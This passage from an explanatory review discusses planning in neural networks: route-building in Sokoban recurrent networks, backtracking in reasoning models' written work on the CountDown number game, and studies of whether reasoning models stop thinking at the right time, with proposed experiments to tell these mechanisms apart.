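The first test can't distinguish between the two readings, and the third supports comparison. The second is less clear because the researchers changed the walls in only a few hand-built levels and did not vary the timing systematically. A better version would use hundreds of levels and open the shorter route before the first route is complete, just after, or much later. A network that only repairs faults would always keep its route. A network that stops comparing routes once it finds a working one would switch if the shorter route opened early but not if it opened late, and a network that never stops comparing would switch whenever the new route was still usable. If the network relied on stored heuristics, its response would depend more on how familiar the layout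 was than on the timing.

These findings come from small networks whose memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it natural to grow routes square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found the same mechanisms in four more separately trained networks of this design, but warn that other designs may learn something different. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to newer Sokoban networks with different numbers of layers. A network with fewer layers seemed to plan less before each move and to make up for it by continuing to plan over the next few moves. It solved nearly as many levels.

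### Backtracking in written reasoning

Reasoning language models, which write out their work before answering, show some of the same behavior. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, sometimes stops partway through a solution, finds a mistake and tries something else, and its text includes the candidates and the reasons for rejecting them.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) studied this with the number game CountDown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one example, the target is 16 and the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22. A search might start with 96 − 78 = 18 and then try 22 − 11 = 11. This is a dead end because no operation on 18 and 11 gives 16. Going back one step and trying 22 ÷ 11 = 2 leads to 18 − 2 = 16.

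The researchers trained one model on complete records of such searches, including the dead ends, and another only on correct solutions. After further training by reinforcement learning, the first model no longer followed the search it had learned to imitate, and the number of wrong attempts it made on each problem changed. Its backtracking was therefore more than a copy of the examples, but this change doesn't by itself show that the model had started to choose its attempts well.

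Written backtracking also differs from backtracking in an ordinary program because the model can't erase a rejected step. The step stays in the text and may influence everything after it. Each word also uses computation that the model can't recover. The text may therefore be a search among solutions, while writing it is control in Demski's sense.

Here too, the model may be comparing approaches, correcting a single one, or writing phrases like "let me check that" out of habit. Researchers could test this by editing copies of a half-finished solution and letting the model continue. They would insert an error in some copies, mention a shorter method without introducing an error in others, and only reword a sentence in the rest. A model that corrects errors should backtrack mainly after the error, one that compares approaches should backtrack after either the error or the shorter method, and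 one that writes these phrases out of habit should backtrack about as often in all three cases.

### Whether models stop thinking at the right time

A model that writes out its reasoning learns when to stop as part of its training, whereas the stopping rules described earlier worked from outside the model, by counting its answers. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) analyzes the choice to stop or continue with the same one-step value of computation that the myopic policy uses. That choice comes before the outcome is known, so a wrong answer after long reasoning does not prove that the reasoning was a waste. Likewise, a person who gives up quickly on a hard problem may have judged correctly that more effort would not help.

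A controlled experiment suggests that models often don't stop reasoning at the best point. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what people know and believe, capping their reasoning at different lengths. On one set of questions, one version of the Qwen model did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens, and a larger version did best with 2,000. On a second set, the larger version did best with 1,000. On complex questions, longer reasoning was associated with worse results. That could be because models write more on harder questions, but difficulty can't explain why a cap would help on the same questions.

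*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions. *MetaCtrl* (2026) attributes overthinking to this kind of poor control and adds a separate controller that can make the model continue, change direction or stop.

A model can stop at the wrong time even when it judges its chances of success accurately. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* notes that training may reward features of long answers whether or not they improve accuracy. Continuing would then have value under the model's learned objective even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate. People also weigh a correct answer against their own time and effort, so a person and a model could expect the same benefit from another minute of thought and still choose differently.

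The paper proposes measuring how much extra computation improves a model's success rate by giving the model the same question many times, each time with a randomly chosen limit on computation. Suppose that raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increases the success rate from 60% to 75% on one question and leaves it at 90% on another. A model that controls its thinking well would use the extra tokens on the first question and stop early on the second. The experiment would measure how well a model controls its computation, but not whether it compares several solutions or corrects a single one.
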